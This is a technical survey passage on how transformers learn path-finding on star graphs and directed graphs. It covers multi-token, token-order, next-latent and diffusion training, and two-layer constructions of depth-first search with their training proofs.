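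Frydenlund's experiments with mixed lengths support this explanation because they show that variety alone can make small star graphs learnable for a decoder. But Kim, He and colleagues also trained on nearly nine times as many examples as Frydenlund, used a different optimiser and had no causal mask in their star-graph experiments. Any of these differences could have contributed to their near-perfect scores.

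Both groups found that fewer runs succeed as graphs grow and that results vary widely between random seeds. Frydenlund suspects that graphs with a more consistent structure of smaller searches would help. Kim, He and colleagues used more varied graphs and had the same problem, so the star shape can't be the only cause.

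## 2025 to 2026: training on several future nodes

Frydenlund's experiments suggested that a network can learn the leading node if training also rewards shorter parts of the backward search. Researchers can do this without changing the graphs by training the network to predict more than one node at each position. In graph A, the network would then have to predict both 5 and 6 after seeing only the start.

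### Several output heads

An output head is the final step of a transformer, which turns the vector at a position into a probability for each token. Multi-token prediction adds further output heads, one for each later token. With $k$ heads and a sequence of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j\big(x_{t+j}\mid x_{\le t}\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the prediction of the $j$-th head and $x_{\le t}$ stands for the tokens up to position $t$. With $k=1$, this is ordinary next-token training. All the heads share the same layers, so the loss of each one helps to shape them. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* uses a version that Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024.

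The network still receives the correct earlier nodes during training. For graph A and two heads, the tasks are:

| Nodes supplied | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, two steps back from the goal | 6, one step back from the goal |
| 1, 5 | 6, by edge look-up | 7, by copying the goal or following two edges |
| 1, 5, 6 | 7, by edge look-up | – |

The first head can still use the Clever Hans shortcut. At the start, however, the second head has to predict 6 without having seen 5, much as in training without the correct prefix. After training, the network uses only its first head, so it still writes one node at a time. If its paths are better, the improvement must come from the weights of the shared layers.

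### Star graphs and binary trees

On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model with 16 million parameters trained with two heads on 500,000 examples found every path. With one head, accuracy stayed at 50% for every amount of training data. Each figure is an average over three runs.

Two heads were enough on these graphs, even though the second head's task at the start is not easy. It has to predict the third node of the path, which is two steps back from the goal, while the leading node is three steps back. At the next position, the second head's target is one step back from the goal, and the network could also find it by following two edges forward.

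The paper then tests whether multi-token prediction helps only by avoiding the shortcut. It trains models on binary trees in which every node along the route has two children. Knowing the correct previous node leaves two candidates for the next one, so edge look-up can't complete any path. If the shortcut were the only problem, next-token training should do as well on these trees as multi-token training.

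Next-token training began to work on the trees, and it improved with more data and larger models. But it still did worse than training on several future nodes in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. The extra predictions must therefore do something besides making the shortcut less useful.

The size of that remaining advantage is hard to judge. A fixed tree shape allows only a limited number of problems, and the paper warns that a large model with plenty of data might memorise them all. It therefore gives more weight to the comparisons with little data or small models. Edge look-up still halves the uncertainty at every fork, so the trees weaken the shortcut, but a network can still gain something from it.

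Adding heads also improved accuracy on two tasks without graphs. In Boolean satisfiability, the model has to give each variable in a formula a value so that every clause is true. On formulas with seven variables and 45 clauses, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one head to 87.5% with seven, although it dropped from 69.5% with three heads to 63.1% with four. On the number game Countdown, seven heads raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

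### One step back from the goal in two layers

To explain the benefit, the paper analyses the smallest star graph that requires a choice, with two arms of three nodes. In its example, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0, so the correct path is 3, 6, 0. The prompt has ten tokens, with the goal placed just before the start.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
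|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Copied by the first layer | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A two-layer network can find the middle node in this way:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it. Position 10, where the network will predict the middle node, therefore picks up the goal, 0. Position 4, which holds the 0 of the edge 6→0, picks up 6.
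2. In the second layer, position 10 looks for tokens equal to 0. It finds them at positions 4 and 9. A large negative score rules out position 9, which is only the goal in the question.
3. Position 10 copies what position 4 picked up in the first layer. The network writes 6.

The first layer does the same copying as in an induction head. The second layer uses the result in the opposite direction from an induction head, matching the target of an edge and returning its source. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model uses the same kind of step to climb from the goal.

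The researchers trained two-layer models on a million such graphs. With two output heads, the first layer attended sharply to the goal when the model predicted the middle node. The model with one head did not show this pattern and failed at the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan had thought the leading node might be learnable by itself on arms this short.

### How the second head trains the first layer

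In the model the paper analyses, the first output head reads the second layer's output, and the second output head reads the first layer's output. The second head's loss therefore depends only on the first layer's weights, and training on it can improve those weights before the second layer has learned anything useful. The paper calls this gradient decoupling.

The calculation is short. The second head has to predict the goal, and the probability it gives is the total attention that position 10 pays to tokens equal to the goal. If $s_j$ is the attention on position $j$, $u_j$ is 1 where the token is the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $f=\sum_j s_ju_j$, then training changes the score of position $j$ in proportion to

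$$s_j\left(\frac{u_j}{f}-1\right).$$

At first, each of the ten positions receives an attention of 0.1. The goal is at two of them, so $f=0.2$. The scores of those two positions rise by 0.4, and the other scores fall by 0.1.

In the example, this favours positions 4 and 9 equally, but the edges are in a new order in every prompt. Position 9 always holds the goal, so it gains 0.4. Position 4 holds the goal in one prompt out of four and gains 0.025 on average. Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold the sources of edges, never the goal, so they each lose 0.1. Attention to position 9 therefore grows fastest from the first step of training.

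(The paper's proof spreads the goal evenly over all eight positions in the edge list, although it can only be at the end of an edge. This changes the averages, but position 9 still gains the most.)

Once the first layer has learned to read the previous position, the second layer only has to match the goal with the same token in the edge list and ignore the copy in the question.

With next-token training, the loss on the middle node affects the first layer only through the second. An untrained second layer attends equally to all ten positions, so the network's prediction averages what the first layer has copied to each of them. The middle node appears somewhere in the edge list but never at position 9, which holds the goal. Training therefore pushes position 10 to attend to the edge list, when the two-layer method needs it to attend to the goal.

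### What the proof leaves out

The theorem shows that training with two output heads leads to the backward step, but only under strong simplifications:

- The network keeps tokens and positions in separate coordinates and has no feed-forward parts. Each output head reads from one fixed layer. The researchers chose this structure after looking at the weights of trained models.
- First-layer attention depends only on the distance between two positions. A lesson learned at position 10 therefore applies automatically at position 4, where the method also needs it.
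- Training happens in two stages. The second head trains the first layer, then the first layer is frozen while the second layer learns the middle node.
- Training takes infinitely small steps, and the theorem doesn't say how many examples a real network would need.

The opposing theorem, on next-token training, proves less than the paper says. It covers only the direction of the first change from untrained weights, and its proof counts only the loss on the middle node. Ordinary training also has a loss term for the goal that follows, and in the paper's setup this term rewards attention to position 9, where the goal is. So the theorem doesn't establish that next-token training as a whole pushes the first layer the wrong way, and the evidence for that failure comes from the trained models instead.

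The two-layer method also gets only the middle node right. In the paper's setup, after the network writes 6, the first layer still finds the goal in the preceding position and the second layer retrieves 6 again, so the answer would be 3, 6, 6. The loss on the last node is large, but its gradient is almost zero because the attention weights are so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores hardly change them. To solve the whole task, a network also needs an ordinary edge look-up.

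To check their results on a more realistic network, the researchers trained standard transformers with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters on a million star graphs with five arms of five nodes. With three output heads, the model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test graphs. With one output head, it reached 97% on training graphs and 20% on test graphs, the same as choosing an arm at random.

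On average over 544 test graphs, the successful model attended mainly to the goal in layers 3 and 4 when writing the leading node, while the other model attended mainly to the start in layers 7 and 8. This fits a search that begins at the goal, but the attention maps don't show the two further steps back that these arms require, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changed the answer. The decoupling argument applies only loosely to a standard transformer, because every output head uses the last layer's vectors, although these still contain what earlier layers have added.

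### Predicting the order of future tokens

Predicting distant tokens with separate output heads is hard. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (August 2025) reports that when a 16-million-parameter model with 16 heads was trained on ordinary text, the loss was higher for each additional token of distance and fell more slowly during training. The paper proposes token-order prediction as an easier alternative. It adds a single output layer that scores every token by how soon it will appear.

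A token that next appears $d$ positions ahead gets the target score $W-d$, where $W$ is the size of the window. Tokens that don't appear in the window get minus infinity. A softmax turns these scores into target weights, and the loss is

$$-\sum_t \text{softmax}(y_t)\cdot\log\text{softmax}(\hat y_t),$$

with the target scores $y_t$ and the network's own scores $\hat y_t$. At the start of graph A, the nodes 5, 6 and 7 get target weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the nodes on the other arm get none. A network can earn part of this credit by copying 7 from the question, and more by stepping back once to 6. Frydenlund's ranking loss, which compares nodes in pairs, rewards the same partial progress.

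The researchers compared the methods on 300,000 star graphs with 30 possible node names, using eight-layer models. DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction chains the extra heads, and each later head also receives the correct tokens before its target. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and lengths include the start node.

| Training | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
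|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek variant, two tokens | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek variant, four tokens | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The DeepSeek variant solved the short arms but did no better than guessing on the longer ones, even with four tokens. The chain of heads may bring the shortcut back, because each head is a transformer layer with its own attention and can look up the next edge in the prompt once it receives the correct previous node.

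The last column is poor evidence that multi-token prediction can't handle five arms of length 5. Two of the models scored 0.1%, while guessing an arm and following it would give 20%, so they had not even learned to follow an arm. In the later eight-layer experiment, three output heads were enough for graphs of the same shape. That experiment used more than three times as many training examples, a lower learning rate and simpler output heads, any of which could explain the difference.

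### Predicting the next internal vector

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (first released in November 2025) leaves tokens aside and trains the network to predict its own future vectors. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final vector at position $t$. A small additional network, which has no attention, takes $h_t$ and the correct next token and predicts $h_{t+1}$. It can repeat this from its own output for $d$ steps. The loss adds

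$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{SmoothL1}\big(h_{t+i},\hat h_{t+i}\big)$$

to the ordinary one, where $\hat h$ is a predicted vector and SmoothL1 is a measure of distance that grows less steeply for large errors. A further term compares the next-token predictions that follow from the real and the predicted vectors. The gradient changes only the predictions, not the vectors they aim at, because the network could otherwise make the task trivial by making all its vectors alike.

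In graph A, the small network receives the vector at the start and the token 5, and has to produce a vector that the output head can decode as 6. Because the small network has no access to the edge list, the vector at the start must already contain the edge 5→6, and also 6→7 for a longer rollout. This pushes the transformer to work out the route before writing any of it.

The paper proves that if both the next-token predictions and the vector predictions are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning a summary of the past that is as good as the full past for predicting the future. The proof follows the rollout, in which the output head reads a token from the vector, the small network updates the vector, and the two steps repeat to the end. Like the constructions discussed earlier, the proof doesn't show that training reaches perfect predictions.

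The vector loss doesn't force a choice of arm either. A vector that stored every edge would let the small network follow whichever node it received. But storing one arm takes less room than storing them all, and the researchers found that smaller vectors helped on star graphs.

They tested the method in Bachmann and Nagarajan's original setting, with 200,000 training graphs, on three kinds of graph: two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five, and seven arms of seven. They set $d$ to two less than the arm length so that the rollout from the start includes the goal. Over five random seeds, next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of the graphs of all three kinds, while multi-token prediction with the same number of steps ahead did not.

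The paper also tests the Belief State Transformer, which trains a second transformer that reads the sequence backward. This model solved the first two kinds of graph and began to fail on the third. Next-latent prediction also improved the recurrent network Mamba on graphs with five arms of five nodes each, so its benefit doesn't depend on attention in the main network.

### Filling in the path from the goal

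A diffusion language model can generate tokens in any order. During training, it learns to recover randomly hidden tokens in a sequence from the visible ones. It has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. To generate a path, the model starts with every position in the path hidden and repeatedly fills in the one it predicts with the highest confidence.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (February 2026) trained diffusion models and ordinary causal transformers, each with 12 layers and 21.5 million parameters, on up to 50 million fresh star graphs. As the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose steeply for the causal models and much more slowly for the diffusion models. This held across ten random seeds and for smaller and larger models.

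The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal towards the start. In graph A, that order is 7, 6, 5, and each node after the first needs a single look-up from the one just written. This is the same as writing the path in reverse, except that nobody has to specify which end to begin from.

Three variants of the task support this explanation:

- When the answer was the reversed path, the causal models needed no more examples than the diffusion models.
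- When the answer was the leading node alone, the diffusion models had no written nodes to build on, and they lost their advantage.
- When the prompt revealed the leading node, both kinds of model again needed similar amounts of data.

Changing the number of positions that the model fills in at once has a similar effect. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, the average accuracy per position was:

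| Positions filled in per step | Accuracy per position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 99.57% |
| 4 | 75.55% |
| 8 | 35.55% |

With eight future nodes at once, accuracy in the middle of the path dropped to about 4%. The model had learned single steps back from the goal but could rarely combine several of them without writing the nodes in between.

The order also adapts to the graph. The researchers built graphs with forks at both ends of the route and gave the model a node in the middle. The model started there and worked outwards in both directions, again avoiding every fork.

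Practical diffusion models often write long texts in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. When the researchers split a ten-node path into two blocks of five, the model filled in the first block from left to right and the second mostly from the goal backward. The leading node is in the first block, so the model has to choose it before filling in the half of the path nearest the goal. The paper shows the order but not the accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the advantage remains.

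Accuracy jumped twice in the causal models that learned the task, with a long plateau in between. The first jump came at the same time as the diffusion models' only jump. The researchers think that both kinds of model learn single steps at that point, and that the causal models then need the plateau to learn to combine them. Probing the models' vectors supports the idea that the two kinds use different methods, since the causal models' vectors recorded each node's distance from the start far more clearly than the diffusion models' did.

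### A new objective or a new order

| Method | Change in training | Change when writing the path |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Extra output heads | None |
| Token-order prediction | One extra output layer | None |
| Next-latent prediction | A small network that predicts vectors | None |
| Diffusion | Hidden tokens to recover, no causal mask | Any order, several passes before the leading node |

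The first three methods change only the training objective. The trained networks are ordinary causal transformers that write the leading node first, so they have to find it in a single forward pass. Their success is direct evidence that gradient descent can reach weights that do this on star graphs of a fixed shape. Next-token training on the path failed to reach such weights with the same data.

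Diffusion changes the objective, the attention mask and the order of generation together. Its success on star graphs is weak evidence that it can choose the route's first node in one pass, because the model writes the rest of the route before it. When the researchers asked for the first node alone, diffusion needed as many examples as the causal models.

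## 2025 to 2026: how two layers can carry out and learn depth-first search

Multi-token prediction and the related methods help a network choose the right first node. A network that writes a search trace can recover from a wrong first node, but to do so it has to return to an earlier node and keep track of the children it has tried. Between 2024 and 2026, theorists worked out how few layers this takes, first on trees and then on general directed graphs, and whether gradient descent can find the weights.

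### Checking for a tree by walking around it

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, study the task of deciding whether an undirected graph is a tree. Their transformer starts at node 1, writes a depth-first tour of everything it can reach, and checks the tour's length, which is $2n-1$ for a tree with $n$ nodes. For graph B without its arrows, $n=4$ and the tour is 1, 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, which has length seven.

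The network needs two kinds of look-up. One finds the parent of the current node by reading the node just before the current node's first appearance in the tour.

The other look-up finds the next edge to try, using the order of the edge list as memory. For every edge, the network counts how many times each of its two nodes has appeared in the list so far. If the list is 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, node 1 has a count of 1 at the first edge and 2 at the second. After the search returns to node 1 along the edge 1–2, the network adds one to node 1's count at that edge and looks for the edge where node 1 has a count of 2, which leads to node 3.

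A transformer of constant size can do all this with about $\log n$ bits of precision. A recurrent network such as Mamba can't, even with written steps, unless its memory grows in proportion to the graph. To prove this, Wen and colleagues use a graph with two hubs, where each remaining node connects to one of them. A final edge joins two consecutively numbered nodes, $k$ and $k+1$. This edge closes a loop if both nodes connect to the same hub, and joins the two halves into a tree if they connect to different hubs. Because $k$ is given only at the end of the input, the network's memory must already hold, for every consecutive pair, whether their hubs differ, which takes about one bit per node. Writing more steps doesn't help, because all information from the input must still pass through the same small memory.

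In experiments on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes, neither Mamba nor transformers with up to 2 million parameters could answer directly. With a written tour, Mamba's accuracy dropped quickly as the graphs grew. The theorem about transformers proves only that suitable weights exist.

### Learning to walk up a tree and back down

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can find such weights for path-finding on trees with a single attention layer. One layer is enough because each edge is given as one vector that contains both the parent and the child. Ma and Sojoudi's one-layer bound applies to prompts that put the parent and the child at separate positions.

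The easier of the two tasks is writing the route from the goal up to the root. A single head compares the current node with the child in each edge and copies the edge that matches. Training adjusts only one matrix, which starts at zero and determines the score for each pair of nodes. The entries that compare a node with itself keep growing while the others stay small, so attention focuses increasingly on the matching edge.

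To produce the route from the root down to the goal, the network writes the path twice. In graph A, it writes the pairs (7,6), (6,5), (5,1) on the way up and (1,5), (5,6), (6,7) on the way down. Every vector also has a direction marker, which is "down" for the edges in the prompt and "up" for the pairs written on the way up.

The first of two heads attends most to vectors that contain the current node and have the opposite marker to the current one. It therefore reads from the prompt on the way up and from the network's own record on the way down. This removes the fork at node 1 on the way down, because the record contains only the pair (5,1), while the prompt contains both 1→2 and 1→5.

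The second head determines the marker for the next pair. The prompt includes a special vector for the root, with a blank in place of the parent and a "down" marker. With the weights that training approaches, and leaving out a common factor, the best "up" vector scores at least 1.25 while the network is below the root, and the best "down" vector scores 0.75. At the root, the special vector scores 1.75 and the best "up" vector scores 1.25, so the marker changes to "down" and the network starts descending.

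The proof assumes that the training data are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, and that the labels are drawn at random from a fixed set. The parts of the network that copy information are fixed in advance, and training changes only the attention scores. Training takes at most about $1/\epsilon$ steps to bring the error down to $\epsilon$ for the upward route and $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ for the double route, ignoring factors that depend on tree size.

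After enough training, the method works on trees of any shape whose labels come from the same set. Yang and colleagues checked this on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children, and the error approached zero on both tasks. The trees can be larger than those in training if there are enough labels, though the bound on the error is then weaker.

During training, the network receives the correct upward route as well as the downward one, so this is the reversed path of Bachmann and Nagarajan with a second pass added. The network never has to recover from a wrong turn, because there are none on the way up a tree, though there can be in a general directed graph. For example, if graph B had a fifth node with an edge 5→4 and no incoming edges, a backward look-up from the goal 4 would match both 3→4 and 5→4, and a search that chose 5→4 would be stuck at node 5.

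### From trees to directed graphs

*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (August 2026) gives a two-layer construction that carries out the full depth-first search on directed graphs, including backtracking. The construction uses hard attention, in which a head reads only the position with the highest score.

The paper also gives a construction for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by always continuing from the unvisited node closest to the start. An attention head can pick out that node in one operation, while an ordinary program has to search the candidates for it.

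A written search can also support other calculations, such as the paper's example of the Strahler number, which measures how much a tree branches. A leaf has the value 0, and any other node takes the highest value among its children, plus 1 if at least two children share it. In graph B, nodes 2, 3 and 4 have the value 0 and node 1 has the value 1. The moves back to a parent help because the search has computed a child's value by the time it leaves that child for good. For a tree with $n$ nodes, the calculation takes $2n-1$ written steps and four layers.

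These are constructions and don't show whether training would find them. Hard attention would also be difficult to train by gradient descent, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which position scores highest.

### Two points for a child, one for the parent

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi gave a two-layer construction that they could also partly train. The first layer does the copying needed for edge look-up. It also records, at each written node, the node before it, and the two nodes together describe one move of the search.

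The second layer has two heads with linear attention. There is no softmax, so the scores themselves are the weights, and contributions from different positions can add up or cancel. Each head gives points to nodes:

- The forward head adds $c_1$ points to every child of the current node and subtracts $c_1$ points from a node each time it appears in the output.
- The backtracking head looks at every written move into or out of the current node. It adds $c_2$ points to the node where the move began and subtracts $c_2$ from the node where it ended.

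The network replaces negative totals with zero, adds the two results, and writes the node with the most points. With $c_1=2$ and $c_2=1$, and ignoring small errors from the copying step, a search of graph B goes like this:

| Written so far | Points from the forward head | Points from the backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 for node 2, 2 for node 3 | None | 2 or 3 |
| 1, 2 | None | 1 for node 1 | 1 |
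| 1, 2, 1 | 2 for node 3 | None | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 for node 4 | 1 for node 1 | 4 |

After 1, 2, the current node has no children, so the forward head adds nothing. The move 1→2 gives node 1 one point, and the search returns to it.

After the output 1, 2, 1, the forward head adds two points each to nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 already appears once in the output, which removes its two points, while node 3 keeps its two. In the backtracking head, the move 1→2 subtracted a point from node 2 and the return 2→1 adds it back, so a completed visit to a child has no net effect on the score.

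The last row shows why $c_1$ has to be larger than $c_2$. Node 3 has an unvisited child and a parent, and both receive points. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ were equal, the network would be as likely to return to the parent as to move on to the child.

The parent always stands out because a search enters each node from its parent only once, and every visit to a child consists of one move out and one move back. The theorem therefore covers only valid traces. A network that always writes the node with the most points produces only valid traces, since that node is always a valid move. If it instead sampled nodes from its predicted probabilities, it could make an invalid move, and the proof doesn't cover what would happen next.

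The width of this network is proportional to the number of nodes $N$, which is close to the minimum width possible. An exact search must distinguish $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes, so the part of the vector that represents them needs at least on the order of $N$ bits.

### Looking ahead with more layers

The two-layer network ignores the goal when it chooses among unvisited children. With $k\geq3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi's construction can check which children are close to the goal. It looks

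$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

edges ahead of the current node:

| Layers | Edges ahead of the current node | Largest distance from child to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |

The first layer copies the ends of the edges and the goal. The second collects each node's direct neighbours and computes the points for ordinary depth-first search. Each of the following $k-3$ layers doubles the distance covered, much as in path-merging, and the last layer gives extra points to unvisited children that can reach the goal within that distance. If no child qualifies, the search continues as before. The construction covers a shorter distance than ideal path-merging, which doesn't use separate layers for copying or for comparing children. Like the main models of Kim, He and colleagues, it has no causal mask.

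In graph A, the goal 7 is three edges from the start. When several children are equally good, the construction takes the one with the lowest number. With three layers, neither child of node 1 qualifies, so the search goes to node 2 first, which is in the wrong arm, and writes ten nodes. With four layers, node 5 qualifies and node 2 doesn't, so the network writes 1, 5, 6, 7.

More layers do not guarantee a shortest path, because the last layer only checks whether a child is close enough to the goal and doesn't compare distances. For example, a graph has the edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3, and the path must lead from node 1 to node 3. With three layers, both children of node 1 qualify. The network takes node 2 first and writes 1, 2, 3, although a single edge leads from 1 to 3.

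Extra layers also don't guarantee a faster search. The construction measures distance in the whole graph, including nodes that the search can't enter again. Take the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 1→4, with start 1 and goal 4. With four layers, only node 4 qualifies, and the search ends after one move. With five layers, node 2 also qualifies, because the route 2→3→1→4 has three edges. That route returns to node 1, which the search has already visited, so the network writes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4 and takes five moves instead of one.

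Ma and Sojoudi also analyse a stricter rule, which picks the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes. They don't claim that their transformer follows it. In the worst case, this rule finds a goal $L+1$ edges away in $2n-L-3$ moves, where $n$ is the number of nodes reachable from the start. With 100 such nodes, it takes 195 moves to reach a goal 3 edges away ($L=2$) and 188 moves to reach one 10 edges away ($L=9$). The extra layers therefore barely reduce the number of moves in the worst case. Efficiency, which the paper defines as the ratio of the shortest distance to the number of moves, does improve.

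### What training has to learn

The learning proof covers only the attention scores in the second layer of the two-layer network. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer in advance, along with the parts of the second layer that copy information and write the result. This leaves four $N\times N$ matrices to train. In the forward head, one matrix compares the current node with the sources of edges and another compares it with the written nodes. In the backtracking head, the other two compare the current node with the beginning and end of each written move.

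All training examples have the same shape. In the smallest case, $N=7$, the edges are 6→5, 5→4, 4→1, 1→2 and 1→3. The search starts at node 6, and the goal is node 7, which has no edges, so the search visits every other node and returns to the start. Its full trace is 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. Training covers the six predictions after the first 4, which include forward moves, returns from dead ends and one return from node 1 to its parent. Larger cases have more dead ends below node 1.

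The training set contains this example under every renaming of the nodes (5,040 for seven nodes), each with equal weight. Since no node name is special, a matrix that starts with one value for "same node" and another for "different nodes" keeps that form throughout training. The four matrices then amount to eight numbers, and Ma and Sojoudi can follow how each number changes.

In two of the matrices, the value for "same node" also has to start slightly above the value for "different nodes". If all entries start out equal, the effect of training depends on which slope the software assigns to a function at its corner. Under a common convention, the backtracking head would never become active if the arithmetic were exact, but in practice rounding errors or random sampling are enough to activate it.

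### Why the forward signal grows twice as fast

Let $X$ be the score of an unvisited child and $Y$ the score of the parent. When the current node has no unvisited children, the parent is the right answer and the scores of all other nodes stay bounded. The probability of a mistake is then roughly proportional to $e^{-Y}$, and so is the push that training gives to $Y$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt}\approx c\,e^{-Y}.$$

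The solution grows like $\log t$, where $t$ is the training time.

When there is an unvisited child, the child's main rival is the parent, whose score is growing as well. The probability of a mistake now depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}\approx c'\,e^{Y-X}.$$

Since $e^Y$ is roughly proportional to $t$, this makes $e^X\,dX/dt$ proportional to $t$, so $e^X$ grows like $t^2$ and $X$ like $2\log t$. One $\log t$ of the growth in the child's score matches the growth of the parent's score, and the other makes mistakes rarer.

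The full equation for $Y$ has another term because training lowers the parent's score at forward steps, where the parent is a wrong answer. Much of the proof shows that this term doesn't dominate and that the two scores keep their two-to-one ratio.

The training loss can't reach zero because both children of node 1 are valid, but each example counts only one of them as correct. Ma and Sojoudi therefore measure success by the total probability the network gives to all valid moves. They prove that the corresponding loss goes to zero for every directed graph with $N$ nodes and every valid trace, at a rate of at least $t^{-(N-1)/N}$. The slowest part is the return to the start of the search, which the training predictions never include. They also provide proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

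### The test with 16 nodes

For the experiment, Ma and Sojoudi used 16 nodes, with eight dead ends below node 1 in the training graph. They trained the full matrices for ten million steps, with 128 random renamings per step. The test consisted of 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs, some of which had loops:

| Correct move | Test states |
|---|---|
| Forward to an unvisited child | 39,715 |
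| Back to a parent other than the start | 20,388 |
| Back to the start | 4,222 |

The two main numbers in the forward head grew with slopes of 1.97 and 2.00 against the logarithm of training time, where the theory predicts 2. The two main numbers in the backtracking head both grew with a slope of 0.99, where the theory predicts 1.

After about 2,000 training steps, the network chose a valid move in 91% of the test states. Nearly all the remaining errors came from states where the current node has both an unvisited child and an edge back to its parent. The parent then gets points from both heads. It should lose its points from the forward head because it is already in the output, but the penalty for visited nodes stays up to about 5 points smaller than the reward for children. The network has to train until the scores are large enough for this gap not to matter. From about 400,000 steps on,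 it chose a valid move in every test state.

This is generalization to new graph shapes. The training graph has 11 edges and no loops, while the densest test graphs have around 100 edges. But all the test graphs have 16 nodes, as in training, and the theorem has the same restriction. The trained matrices have no row or column for a 17th node. One could probably build larger matrices by hand from the same few numbers, since the rule doesn't depend on the node names, but that would change the network. The result also doesn't explain the difficulty that Kim, He and colleagues measured on larger graphs. Their models had to learn every layer, without a fixed first layer or a set of examples in which all names are interchangeable.

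The test also gives the network a correct trace up to each state. The trained network makes a valid choice in every state, so it should be able to continue such searches from its own output, at least if it always writes the highest-scoring node.

### Several nodes in one vector

At each step, a network that uses continuous thoughts feeds its output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* shows that, with suitable weights, this vector can hold every node the search has reached so far as a sum of the nodes' vectors.

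In graph A, the first thought would add nodes 2 and 5 to the start, the second would add 3 and 6, and the third would add 4 and 7. Three steps are therefore enough to show that the goal is reachable, while a depth-first search that enters the wrong arm first takes nine moves. The number of continuous steps depends on the distance to the farthest node that must be reached, whereas a depth-first search of $N$ nodes can take up to $2N-2$ moves. If 41 nodes are all within five edges of the start, 5 continuous steps replace up to 80 moves.

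The shorter search shows only whether the goal is reachable. It doesn't write a route, and its intermediate steps aren't readable as a list of nodes. A search trace does give a route once the dead ends are removed.

Training can produce both kinds of search, at least in simplified settings. Ma and Sojoudi cite a proof by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) that two-layer transformers can learn reachability in directed graphs with continuous thoughts. However, each written node in a trace gives the network a correct answer to learn from, while the correct vector for a continuous thought is hard to specify.

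In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training on the final answers alone, using a series of increasingly difficult problem sets. Once the network has learned one set, the vector from which it predicted the answer becomes the first thought for the next set, and so on. The idea is that the answer to an easier problem is a useful intermediate step in a harder one.

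Gatmiry and colleagues report that this works for graph reachability, multi-digit addition and parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), and that it does at least as well as methods that require correct intermediate steps. When the prompt listed the candidate answers, training got stuck because the network learned to copy one of them without doing the computation. Hiding the candidates in some examples solved this. On graph reachability, the network could also forget earlier stages when training updated only its most recent thoughts, so they regularly test all earlier stages and go back to any that have got worse.

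Their theorem covers only parity. It shows that, with probability at least one quarter, a single large training step directs at least 99% of the attention to the latest thought. It assumes that this thought already contains the exact answer to the previous, easier problem. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of building on easier answers but doesn't show how a network learns to search a graph.

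### Rewards for the final answer alone

Learning to write traces without correct examples is a different problem, because the network must choose definite tokens and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, this reward was enough for a transformer to learn to follow a chain when training included short problems.

Without such problems, a network may have nothing to learn from. If it picks each node at random from 12 names, it gets a single step right once in 12 attempts, but four steps in a row only once in about 20,000.

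Following a chain requires only edge look-up, so this success gives little evidence about the backtracking head. Depth-first search is harder to learn from rewards because several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same answer. On a star graph with two arms, a network that picks an arm at random and follows it reaches the goal half the time, and then receives the same reward as a full search. A correct return to a parent is rewarded only if the network then finds the goal.

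Training on returns to earlier nodes may matter here too. The depth-2 training trees that made the difference in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* are the smallest in which the search may have to go back to a node other than the root. Every training example for Ma and Sojoudi's network includes the same kind of return.
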